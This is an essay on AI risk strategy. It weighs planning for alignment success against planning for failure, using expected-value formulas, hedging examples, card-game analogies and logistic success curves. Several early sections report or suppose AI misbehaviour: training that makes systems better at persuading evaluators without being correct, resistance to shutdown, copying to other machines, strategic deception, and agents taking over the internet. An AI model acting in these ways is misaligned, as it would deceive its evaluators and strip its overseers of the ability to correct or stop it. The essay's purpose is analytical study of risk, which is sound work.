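# Planning for AI Success and for AI Failure: Whether to Prepare for the Case Where Alignment Fails

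## What it means to plan for success or for failure

AI alignment is the task of getting an AI system's goals and behaviour to match what its developers, or humanity at large, intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and misaligned if it pursues others. A misaligned system can appear without anyone wanting one, because developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and they cannot fully predict what the training will produce.

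The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways alignment can fail. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

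A misaligned AI system has the wrong goals, but developers may still keep it harmless with safety measures. Loss of control means that those measures have also failed. AI systems then operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. AI takeover, in which AI systems hold decisive power over humanity, is one form of loss of control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control comes in levels, and that AI can disrupt people's lives badly enough for them to lose some control without any AI system gaining it.

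Extinction would be permanent, and losing control of an AI system might be too, even if people survived. The usual argument is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to gather resources and resist interference, whatever its final goal. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on this kind of system because one that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that merely behaves unpredictably. If it could also copy itself to new machines and block attempts to shut it down, people might never get another chance to correct it.

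Not all definitions of loss of control include permanence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares definitions and finds that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible, while several expert statements describe it as having no clear way back.

Strategists sort possible futures into branches. In the success branch, people build powerful AI and humanity keeps control, or the AI serves humanity well. In the failure branch, alignment fails and humanity dies out or permanently loses control. A future in which nobody builds powerful AI belongs to neither branch. If a misaligned system appears but someone notices and the operators shut it down in time, that future belongs to the success branch, even though alignment failed for a while. So "failure" can mean an event (alignment fails)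 or a final outcome (humanity has lost for good). Much of the confusion about planning for failure comes from mixing up these two meanings.

### How far experts disagree about the likelihood

Experts disagree widely about how much harm AI could cause. Bengio and colleagues report that some find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the capabilities needed to cause such outcomes, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The main points of disagreement are what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them.

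The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably serious and permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg gave the most pessimistic answers, 60 to 80 percent. Other respondents called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to make any estimate.

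Experiments don't settle the question either. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on that evidence. The grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, and covers systems only up to mid-2025. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. By July both Anthropic and OpenAI had said that their models had acted on their own, beyond the tasks people had set. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies gave more time to safeguards (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Associated Press). Amodei's warning is a forecast, and the incidents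 the companies described fall well short of a permanent loss of control, but it has become harder for planners to treat the chance of failure as negligible.

### Two readings of "planning only for success"

The advice to plan only for success can mean working only on projects that could still help bring success about. This includes alignment research and campaigning for slower development, but excludes any project that would help only after humanity had already lost. Someone who follows the advice in this sense thinks about failure all the time, because their work is to prevent it.

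Planning for success can also mean planning only for what to do once success is secure. If humanity has powerful AI and firm control over it, people will still have to settle who gets the wealth and how to make decisions that might bind their descendants for centuries. Work on these questions improves what follows success without making success more likely.

People can easily accept working to make alignment succeed and reject planning for what follows, or the reverse. A researcher who thinks alignment will fail unless far more people work on it may see plans for sharing the wealth from AI as nonessential. An economist who writes about sharing that wealth and leaves alignment to the engineers is planning for success but doing nothing to bring it about. The two also need different arguments, since the claim that effort is wasted once the outcome is fixed is a reason to work while the outcome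 is open, but doesn't support a plan that assumes alignment has succeeded.

### Four kinds of action

Planning for failure covers at least four kinds of action, and they differ in when they take effect.

- Prevention changes the odds of failure before anything has gone wrong. Better training methods belong here, as does a decision not to build a particular system.
- Stopping a failure in progress starts once a misaligned system is acting against its operators, while people still have the means to intervene.
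- Damage limitation makes a completed failure less bad. People do the work beforehand, and the benefit arrives after control has gone for good.
- Recovery brings back, after a failure, options that people had lost.

One version of damage limitation is what Lukas Finnveden calls "backup plans for misaligned AI" in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects. Finnveden asks which properties people would prefer in AI systems that seize power despite efforts to align them, and how developers might make those properties more likely. An AI with even slight concern for humans might leave them a small utopia, because the solar system is a negligible fraction of the resources it could reach. Finnveden considers all such plans significantly worse than alignment.

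Of the four items on this list, the advice to work only where success is still possible allows prevention and stopping a failure in progress, because both can still lead to success. It excludes damage limitation and recovery. The advice to plan only for life after success excludes all four.

### Hedging and changing the odds

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* (Vaniver, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on AI risk, distinguishes hedging from changing the odds. A hedge pays off in the bad case without changing how likely that case is. In the post's example, a forecast gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a planned hike. Bringing an umbrella is in effect a small bet on rain, since the umbrella is valuable if it rains and extra weight if it doesn't. The chance of rain stays at 10 percent unless the walker moves the hike to another day.

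Hedging has a cost, which Vaniver's other example shows more clearly. A farmer expects to harvest 100 bushels of wheat, has $550 in costs, and faces a price between $4 and $8 a bushel. At the middle price the farmer makes $50; at the lowest, the farmer loses $150. The farmer can reduce this variation by betting that the price will be low, because the bet pays when wheat is cheap and loses money when wheat sells well. The trader on the other side expects a profit, so on average the farmer pays for the protection. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so comparing options this way means counting the hedge's cost in the good cases as well as its payoff in the bad ones.

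The distinction is much older than the AI debate. Economists who study insurance separate measures that lower the probability of a loss, such as stronger doors against burglars, from measures that lower its size, such as sprinklers against fire. Some measures do both, as good brakes make a crash less likely and less severe. In *Hedging as Reward Augmentation in Probabilistic Graphical Models*, Bhattacharjya and Marinescu formalize hedging as adding a reward to a probabilistic model of the agent's decision. They treat this as analogous to intervening in the model.

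Financial bets can't hedge every risk. Vaniver considers betting on a default by the United States government and concludes that whoever took the other side would probably go under with the rest of the financial system and be unable to pay. The remaining protection is more like "food and gold and guns". Vaniver adds that some risks have no protection at all.

With AI, whether an action counts as a hedge also depends on which bad event one has in mind. A plan for shutting down a misaligned system is a hedge against alignment failing, because it helps in that case without making it less likely. If the bad event is humanity permanently losing control, the same plan is not a hedge, because it changes how likely that event is. Two people can therefore agree on everything the plan does and still disagree about whether it is "planning for failure".

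### Five test cases

A shutdown mechanism is the clearest example of a way to stop a failure in progress, but it might not work when people need it. Bengio and colleagues list resistance to shutdown among the ways a misaligned system might keep pursuing its goal, and cutting power to one data centre achieves little if copies are running in another. Operators may also use the mechanism for prevention, by shutting down a system during testing before it has done anything dangerous.

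Bunkers are harder to classify because they could serve either damage limitation or recovery. If the people inside survive while AI systems keep power outside, the bunker is damage limitation. If they come out and rebuild, it is recovery, and the failure was never irreversible. Either way, bunkers suit a pandemic, including one engineered with AI help, better than a takeover, because hostile AI systems could search for the people inside. Vaniver counts an event called SHELTR weekend as a personal hedge of this sort against biological risk, which accounted for only a few percentage points of the expected future but seemed like something a person could plausibly affect. This turned out to be less plausible than Vaniver had hoped.

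Training an AI not to be spiteful is damage limitation with some side effects on the odds of failure. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. They expect the work to matter mostly if alignment fails, because a spiteful AI could then cause suffering for its own sake or fight ruinous conflicts. But they note that spite could also keep aligned AIs from forming alliances that deter misaligned ones, so reducing it might help prevent or stop a takeover. On the other hand, an aligned AI that seems less spiteful may get worse deals from its rivals. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton think this effect is probably small, but they are less sure that developers can shape a misaligned system's goals at all. If developers can't, the training belongs to none of the four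 kinds.

Whether a commitment to pause is prevention or a response to failure depends on what triggers it. A developer that promises to halt training when a safety test gives a bad result is trying to prevent failure. If the trigger is a system already acting against its operators, the promise is part of a plan for stopping a failure in progress, and probably an incomplete part, since halting the next training run does nothing about copies already at large. In either case, a commitment that the developer abandons under competitive pressure may not change the odds of failure.

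In the last case, Vaniver and a spouse sold their shares in OpenAI, partly because of their views about the company but mostly because, in worlds where they are still alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares have probably become worthless one way or another. The sale is a hedge that protects their savings in futures where humanity survives, which makes it nearly the reverse of a bet on disaster. It doesn't make failure rarer, easier to stop, or less bad for anyone, so it is none of the four kinds. It comes closest to planning for life after success, on the scale of one household. It would become prevention if the sellers gave the proceeds to alignment research. Selling arguably also slows the company down by raising its cost of capital, though the effect of a single household must be tiny.

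### What irreversibility rules out

A failure is irreversible if no later human action can restore the options that people lost. Contingency planning for such a failure can seem pointless, because if nothing can be done afterwards, there seems to be no reason to plan for it.

The argument that planning for failure is pointless because the failure would be permanent assumes that a contingency plan can only help after the failure is complete. That is true of plans for recovery, but people can also act earlier, to prevent a failure or to stop one in progress. The permanence of the loss is the best reason for prevention. The argument overlooks the chance to stop a failure in progress because it uses "failure" for both the first breakdown of alignment and the final outcome. The breakdown may be reversible even if the outcome is not.

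The benefits of damage limitation come after the loss, but the work has to be done before it. People write wills even though death is irreversible. Damage limitation would be pointless only if all irreversible failures were equally bad, or if nobody could influence which of them occurs. Either claim might be true, but the fact that failure is irreversible doesn't establish it.

Even for recovery, the slogan holds only when the loss is final, and planners may not know that in advance. Stix and colleagues include a middle category of events that people can contain only with difficulty and perhaps great sacrifice. Someone living through such an event could easily mistake it for the end, and a plan would help them. A critic of failure planning can still argue that such plans achieve too little or draw people away from prevention, but those claims about what the effort achieves need their own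 evidence.

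## The case for planning only for success

People who recommend planning only for success usually give one of two reasons. Some think nobody can do anything useful about failure. Others think humanity will probably survive the arrival of powerful AI, and that the bigger question is how good the future will be afterwards.

### The expected-value formula

Let p be the probability of success, S the value of the future after success, and F its value after failure. The expected value (EV) of the future is

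EV = pS + (1 − p)F

An action can change p, S or F. Writing Δ for a small change, the action is worth about

(S − F)Δp + pΔS + (1 − p)ΔF

The first term is the gain from making success more likely. Any probability that moves from failure to success gains the difference in value between them. The second term is the gain from improving success, and p multiplies it because the improvement only counts if success happens. The third term is the gain from making failure less bad, which only counts if failure happens. (The exact change also includes Δp(ΔS − ΔF), which is negligible when the changes are small.)

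Suppose alignment has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the future is worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, in arbitrary units. The expected value of the future is then 70. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 1. Raising the value of the future under success by 1 adds 0.7, and raising its value under failure by 1 adds 0.3.

Prevention raises the probability of success. So does stopping a failure in progress, because it turns what would have been a permanent loss into a success. Deciding how to share the wealth from AI affects how good a success would be, and damage limitation makes a failure less bad.

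The third term disappears if no available action changes F, but F being zero isn't enough. The zero point is a choice of scale, as with temperature, and ice at 0°C can still get colder.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a version with only two terms, which add up to an action's gain over a baseline of wasting the same time or money. "Existential impact" is the part of the gain that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and "trajectory impact" is the part from changing the value of the future if no catastrophe happens. The model has no third term for changing the value of the future if a catastrophe does happen, because it fixes that value at zero.

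### The argument from helplessness

The claim that planning for failure is useless amounts to the claim that ΔF is zero. The full argument has four premises:

1. Failure is final, so nothing people do afterwards can help.
2. All failures are about equally bad.
3. Nothing people do beforehand changes how bad a failure will be.
4. Planning for failure uses up effort that success needs.

The argument doesn't need all of its first three premises. The second alone makes ΔF zero, and so do the first and third together, since they rule out helping after the failure or before it. Whether people can influence how bad a failure is is partly an empirical question, and the evidence on it needs separate treatment.

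The argument needs the fourth premise to show that planning for failure is harmful as well as useless. The premise is probably true of a talented alignment researcher who switches to damage limitation, but less obviously true of someone whose skills would add little to alignment research.

If ΔF is small but not zero, the formula gives a break-even point. Suppose a year of someone's work could raise p by a tenth of a percentage point. When p is 0.8, a year of damage limitation would have to improve failure by 0.5 percent of the gap in value between failure and success to be worth as much. When p is 0.1, about 0.11 percent of the gap would be enough. So a pessimist who wants to ignore failure needs to be more confident than an optimist that nobody can make failure less bad.

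### Playing to your outs

Card players make a version of this argument. In Magic: The Gathering, each player tries to reduce the other's life total to zero, and an "out" is a card that would save a player who is losing.

Suppose a card player's opponent has 5 life left and will win right after the player's next turn. The player can play one card now and one next turn, and holds a spell that restores 4 life and a spell that deals 2 damage. Two of the 20 cards left in the deck deal 3 damage. Healing now would make the defeat narrower, but the player would still lose, because the extra life isn't enough to survive the coming attack and a 3-damage card next turn would leave the opponent with 2 life. Dealing 2 damage now leaves the opponent with 3 life, so the player wins if the next card drawn is one of the two that deal 3 damage. The chance of that is 10 percent, and no other line of play can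 win.

Dealing the damage is right because losing by one point counts the same as losing by twenty. In a tournament that awarded points for remaining life, healing might be the better play.

Jeffrey Ladish applied the idea to AI in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had written that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky used the phrase to mean raising the log odds of survival. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling of the odds counts as the same amount of progress. Going from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 therefore counts as much as going from 1:1 to 2:1, although the second improvement is far larger in expected value. But if the effects of two plans are known, the one that raises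 the log odds more also raises the probability more, so using log odds changes how progress feels but not which plan is better.

Ladish thought the two slogans described the same strategy and that "dying with dignity" was a demotivating name for it. A good Magic player who is far behind knows that most ways the game could go end in a loss, and keeps looking for a way to win.

The post also warns against picking one unlikely, clever scheme and acting as if it will work. A card player knows which outs are in the deck, but with AI, people may have to spend most of their time searching for outs, such as alignment methods that might work or policies that would slow the race between developers. Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one thing that has to go right for humanity to survive, even if the other things survival depends on will probably go wrong. Yudkowsky's objection to assuming success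 is a separate dispute about plans that rely on many convenient assumptions.

Several commenters on Ladish's post thought cards and reality differ too much for the metaphor to work. Someone who believes there is only one way out may take dangerous risks for it and destroy other ways out that nobody had noticed. One commenter observed that if the next few turns might be less devastating than they look, ordinary good play beats playing to outs. In the example above, if there is a 30 percent chance that the attack is weaker than it looks, and the extra life would let the player survive a weak attack and then win half the time, healing wins 15 percent of games and dealing damage still wins 10 percent.

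Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find and admitted to not knowing of any. Ladish described working on things that outs might require and hoping that someone would find one. Another commenter worried that a hundred people each playing to their own outs would undermine one another's efforts. Ladish thought that too few people trying to make good plans was a bigger problem than too many making reckless ones. That may be right, but as one commenter pointed out, doing huge damage is much easier than solving alignment, so a few reckless people could cancel out the benefit of more people trying to make good plans.

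### Survival-weighting

Playing to your outs is a way to raise p, while survival-weighting is a method for choosing between projects that affect S, based on what each achieves in the futures where people are still around to benefit from it.

*Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning* applies this to the sale of OpenAI shares described earlier. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an owner has shares worth $100 and gives humanity a 30 percent chance of surviving to 2040. If humanity survives, the shares have a one in five chance of being worth $200 and are otherwise worthless, so they are worth $40 on average, while the cash from selling them is worth $100. The owner should sell, and should do the same if the chance of survival were 90 percent, because that chance multiplies the value of both the shares and the cash and so cancels out.

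The overall chance of survival does affect the choice between spending now and saving for later. Vaniver writes that how much to invest in having an impact can depend on this chance, just as cleaning up a park is worth less if there will probably be no visitors. Vaniver gives playing a lot of video games as a personal example.

Vaniver, who used to work at MIRI, adds that it offers its staff no retirement plan. Vaniver thinks the reason was at first that people probably wouldn't need retirement money even if humanity survived, and later that humanity probably wouldn't survive. In the formula, the first reason is a belief about S and the second is a belief about p, but both are reasons not to save for retirement.

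Vaniver's best guess is that an AI race will end in disaster and that one person can't do much about it. Vaniver gives only a 10 to 20 percent chance that a company such as Anthropic will begin building self-improving AI within the next year, but roughly a 99 percent chance of doom if one does. Vaniver's long-term projects could prove worthwhile in the remaining cases. They include two avocado trees grown from pits in 2023, which will take about a decade to bear fruit.

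Survival-weighting gives little guidance on whether to work on S. The post explicitly doesn't recommend ignoring actions that change the odds, and its author went to a protest against the AI race. Survival-weighting also doesn't show that F is fixed. A person choosing retirement savings can ignore futures without survivors, since nobody will be alive to spend the money, but someone who cares about what happens after a takeover, such as whether the AI systems cause suffering, can't ignore those futures for that reason.

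### Why planning for success still means studying failure

Even if nobody can change F, the first term of the formula remains, and p depends on how things go wrong. Let q be the probability that a dangerous misaligned system appears, and r the probability that people stop it in time if it does. Ignoring other causes of failure,

p = 1 − q(1 − r)

If the chance that alignment fails (q) is 0.4, and the chance of a good outcome despite failure (r) is 0.5, then the overall chance of a good outcome (p) is 0.8. Halving q to 0.2 raises p to 0.9, and so does raising r to 0.75 with q still at 0.4. A planner who assumes that alignment will work has set q to zero, which makes r look irrelevant, and so overlooks one of the two ways to raise p.

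The helplessness argument rules out only damage limitation and recovery, so someone who accepts all four of its premises should still want shutdown plans, drills, and researchers who try to work out how a safety measure would break. In the card game, the player has to work out how the opponent is going to win before knowing that healing is a mistake.

### What success leaves undecided

The second reason to concentrate on success holds even if preparing for failure could help. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, argues in *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, that humanity could survive and still have a far worse future than it might have had. He claims that improving the future if humanity survives deserves priority "in the same ballpark" as work on survival, which he doesn't recommend abandoning.

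*Introducing Better Futures* uses an example in which humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century. If humanity survives, the future is 10 percent as good as the best feasible one, meaning the future we would get if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile. If failure is worth zero, the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

Guaranteeing survival would raise the expected value from 0.08 to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if we survive, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10 to 12.5 percent of the best feasible would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

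Doing both would gain 0.92 rather than 0.74, because the improvement to the future would also apply in the 20 percent of cases that humanity would otherwise have lost. The interaction, negligible for small changes, adds 0.18 here, so each kind of work makes the other more valuable.

MacAskill and Trammell (2025) work through other estimates in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, a supplement to the series. Each ratio below is the gain from improving the future divided by the gain from securing survival.

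| Chance of survival | Value of the future given survival | Ratio for a one-point change in each | Ratio for solving each problem completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

The ratio depends heavily on the choice of measure. In the 80 percent case, it is 8 if each number rises by one percentage point, but 36 if the same share of each problem goes away. Neither ratio measures what a year of work would achieve.

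The ratio is above 1 only when the chance of survival is higher than the value of the future given survival. Someone who gives humanity a 10 percent chance of survival, and expects a future half as good as possible if it survives, gets the opposite answer, because guaranteeing survival gains 0.45 and perfecting the future gains 0.05. So the two arguments for planning only for success tend to appeal to different people, playing to your outs to those who think humanity probably won't survive and the *Better Futures* example to those who think it probably will.

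MacAskill and Trammell also argue that the average value of a surviving future overstates the benefit of saving one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 percent, while a badly run one has a 38 percent risk and a future worth 1 percent. Averaged over both, the risk is 20 percent and the future is worth 10 percent, as before. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 1.9 percent on average. Work on survival is then about a fifth as valuable as the 10 percent average suggests.

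The numbers are invented, and the correlation could run the other way. MacAskill and Trammell suggest, for example, that if efficient algorithms can get far more out of a given amount of computing power, the transition to dangerous AI is faster and riskier, but the future after it could also be more valuable. They find this less convincing than their main argument and admit that it is debatable.

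### Whether survival would be enough

The example assumes that a surviving future is worth only 10 percent of the best one, which sounds pessimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that near-best futures are a narrow target, like a small island that a ship is trying to reach. The ship would probably arrive if it navigated well or if the island were hard to miss. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that if survival very probably led to a near-best future, there would be more to gain from ensuring survival.

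The opposing view goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which says to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* traces the rule to an assumption it calls Dichotomy, that every future falls into either a nearly worthless cluster or an extremely good one, and that no action can move a future outside these clusters. If Dichotomy holds, ΔS and ΔF in the formula are both roughly zero, so the only thing we can improve is the chance of success.

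A hypothetical case shows how Maxipok can go wrong. Terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 percent risk of human extinction. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also entrench authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. If the future is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

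In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the same paper, one reader objected that a rule of thumb can be useful without being right every time. The reader also proposed a weaker Dichotomy: most ways of permanently locking society into a worse course would destroy more than 90 percent of the future's value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. Another commenter pointed out a practical advantage of Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape it. This second objection seems better to me because it holds even if *Against Maxipok* is right about how much value is at stake.

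### Objections and replies

MacAskill and Trammell regard tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would produce, as the weakest point in their case. Most people don't want to die, so there is a large hidden demand for reducing the risk of extinction. The US government values a statistical life at roughly $10 million, and from this they calculate that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. Few people care as much about who gets to use other solar systems. A single company or foundation can also pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment, whereas rights for AI systems and rules for space probably need legislation or international agreement.

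They reply that work on AI takeover looked as hopeless a decade ago, and that they were sceptical of it themselves. Research then clarified what might help, and new organisations gave people somewhere to work on it. This is encouraging, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, and fields that never became tractable are easy to forget.

They estimate that improving the future is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two roughly cancel. They also estimate that the problem is about 100 times larger in scale. Taken literally, that would put work on the future about 100 times ahead of work on survival, but they conclude only that it is at least comparable. The caution is sensible because each estimate is a rough guess and multiplying them compounds the errors.

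Another objection is that none of this matters unless humanity survives first. The formula already accounts for this by multiplying ΔS by p. Without the risk of extinction, perfecting the future in the example would gain 0.90 instead of 0.72. But the formula doesn't determine when to do the work. If the important decisions come after the danger has passed, people could secure survival now and improve the future later.

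Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if we put off planning for success, it may be too late. Whoever holds power when human-level AI arrives could write a constitution, build an AI system whose goal is to enforce it, and keep copies of the original system to check that its successors have the same goal. This arrangement could last indefinitely. The essay also answers critics who say that only preventing extinction has predictable long-term effects. After a takeover, AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own, so anyone who thinks preventing takeover improves the long-term future is already judging one civilisation better than another, and can't dismiss all such judgments as hopeless.

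Another objection is that it is too early to plan, because future AI systems will be able to do much of the work and plans made now may turn out to be irrelevant. MacAskill and Trammell agree that this greatly reduces the expected value of planning now, but think that value can still be high even after a 90 percent cut. They also suggest working on small present-day versions of the problems, such as rules for asteroid mining, which could set precedents for dividing up resources much further away. They acknowledge that new fields take years to produce useful results, and that their case is stronger if human-level AI is at least three years away.

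Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems but not all of them. A commenter on the paper's forum page complained that this assumes people can align or control a superintelligence, which nobody has established. The complaint doesn't refute the case for preparing, but the value of preparing does fall as p falls.

Moorhouse made more modest claims when readers questioned him in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. He agreed that binding space treaties might not hold and said he didn't think space governance should be the next big cause. He also said the case for most of Forethought's work doesn't require caring about the next million years, because the changes could matter enormously within people's own lifetimes.

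### Where an AI takeover fits

*Better Futures* supports ignoring failure less than its two-way split suggests. MacAskill and Trammell count humanity as having survived unless something has practically guaranteed a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. They chose this cutoff because, from many perspectives, a future after an AI takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. A takeover that left the future 1 percent as good as the best feasible one would therefore count as survival in their model, but as failure in this report.

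The cutoff also makes the third term tiny by definition. With a 20 percent chance of failure, raising every failed future from zero to the cutoff would add 0.0002, a hundredth of the gain from guaranteeing survival. Any larger improvement would move the future into the surviving category and count there instead.

MacAskill and Trammell do want people to work on such improvements. The neglected ways they mention to make the future better include getting misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future even if it kills everyone. They also recommend choosing the values that developers try to give a superintelligence so that it would guide humanity well if alignment succeeded and still produce a good future if alignment failed and it took over.

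## Assuming success when choosing what to work on

A strategist who wants to make success more likely still has to choose between projects, and most projects help only under certain conditions. Drafting an international treaty on AI is useful if governments might sign it. A tool for inspecting an AI system's internal workings is useful if developers have time to act on the results. When a condition is unlikely to be met, the strategist needs a way to judge how much the project is still worth.

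### Conditioning on success and weighting by impact

Conditioning on success means choosing actions as if some assumption needed for success were true. For example, a researcher might assume that governments will agree to slow AI development and choose the project that would help most after the agreement, without considering how likely the agreement is.

Weighting by impact means multiplying each scenario's probability by how much effort changes the outcome in that scenario. An unlikely scenario can still get the most weight, but its low probability reduces that weight.

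Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that governments reach the agreement. A treaty project would raise the chance of success by 5 percentage points if they do and have no effect otherwise. A technical project would raise it by 1 point either way. Someone who assumes the agreement will happen compares 5 points with 1 and picks the treaty project. Weighting by impact favours the technical project, because a 10 percent chance of gaining 5 points is worth only 0.5 points. If the treaty project would add 20 points after an agreement, its weighted value would be 2 points, and both methods would favour it.

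Conditioning on a scenario does no harm if effort makes no difference in the others, because they add nothing to the total. It leads to mistakes when effort makes a small difference in a likely scenario that the planner has set aside. A 1-point gain in a scenario with a 60 percent chance is worth as much as a 10-point gain in one with a 6 percent chance, but a planner who looks only at the unlikely scenario never compares the two.

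The probabilities also matter because people care about things besides success. A commenter on Ladish's post imagines a drastic or expensive measure that might reduce the risk from AI. It might be worth a lot of pain if it improves humanity's chances by 2 percent, but the same pain is much harder to justify for an improvement of 0.02 percent. Someone who acts as if the measure will work can't tell these cases apart.

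A planner may also have misjudged which scenarios are hopeless. Suppose someone puts all their effort into a scenario with a 5 percent chance, and then a discovery makes effort equally useful in a scenario with a 10 percent chance. They should switch, since the same work would be worth twice as much there, but they will only find out if they have kept track of the scenarios they set aside.

### The logistic success curve

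How much extra work helps depends partly on how likely success already is. It achieves little if success is almost guaranteed or almost impossible. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, is a simple model of this.

Let x be the amount by which progress on alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem, so that x is negative if progress falls short. The chance of success is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

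When progress exactly matches difficulty, x is 0 and p is 50 percent. The chance isn't simply 0 below that point and 1 above it, because luck and other unknown factors also affect the outcome. Differentiating gives the slope of the curve:

dp/dx = p(1 − p)

A small amount of progress therefore raises the chance of success by roughly that amount multiplied by p(1 − p).

| Chance of success before the extra work | p(1 − p) | Gain from 0.1 units of progress |
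|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.5 points |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | about 0.9 points |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | about 0.1 points |

On this model, a small amount of progress does about 25 times as much good when the chance of success is 50 percent as when it is 1 percent or 99 percent.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, describes the same effect in terms of odds. Amber has invested in a company that wants to build drones. Coral, a security expert, thinks the project's head doesn't take security seriously enough for the drones ever to be secure. Amber hopes that good advice could raise the chance of success from 0 to 10 percent. Coral replies that advice multiplies the odds instead of adding percentage points. If the odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against, advice that makes success five times as likely only improves them to 200,000 to 1.

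Coral's example amounts to a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0005 percent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would take a project from 15 percent to about 47 percent, or from 99 percent to 99.8 percent. Coral concludes that at some point people have to give up on what they can't save.

Nobody has measured the curve for AI alignment, and the exact numbers depend on its shape. If uncertainty about the difficulty followed a normal distribution, a small amount of progress would be worth about 15 times as much at a 50 percent chance of success as at a 1 percent chance, not 25 times.

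The slope is also misleading for large steps. Five units of progress would raise a 1 percent chance of success to 60 percent, a gain of 59 points, but would raise a 50 percent chance to just over 99 percent, a gain of 49. So someone hoping for a breakthrough has less reason to abandon a nearly hopeless scenario than someone making small improvements does.

Someone's overall estimate of success doesn't settle how much their work can achieve either. Three people might each give humanity a 10 percent chance:

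- Ana thinks the chance is 10 percent however hard alignment turns out to be. The slope is 0.09.
- Ben thinks alignment is either impossible, with 90 percent probability, or so easy that success is certain. The slope is zero, because nothing he does matters.
- Chloe thinks alignment is impossible with 80 percent probability, and that otherwise success is a coin flip. The average slope is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, all of it from the coin-flip case.

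Ana, Ben and Chloe agree about the odds but should plan differently. Chloe has good reason to concentrate on the coin-flip case, as long as she remembers that it has only a 20 percent chance of being real.

### Which scenarios deserve the effort

If the slope were all that mattered, people should work on scenarios where the outcome could go either way. Someone who thinks success is 90 percent likely would study scenarios in which alignment is harder than they expect, while someone who thinks success is 10 percent likely would study scenarios in which alignment is easier. An optimist can therefore work on pessimistic scenarios without believing that they will happen.

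But the slope measures only the effect of a unit of progress, and a year of work produces more units in some scenarios than in others. At a 90 percent chance of success, the slope is 0.09, compared with 0.25 at 50 percent. If a year of work produces three times as much progress in the easier scenario, it is worth 0.27 there, and the easier scenario is the better one to work on. Such a difference is plausible, because problems that are easier to solve are often easier to make progress on.

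The number of people already working on a scenario also matters. Suppose 100 researchers work on a scenario with a 50 percent chance of success, and 4 work on an equally likely scenario with a 10 percent chance of success. If the value of adding one more researcher is the slope divided by the number already there, it is 0.25/100 = 0.0025 in the first scenario and 0.09/4 = 0.0225 in the second. Adding a researcher to the second scenario therefore has nine times the value, even though its slope is lower.

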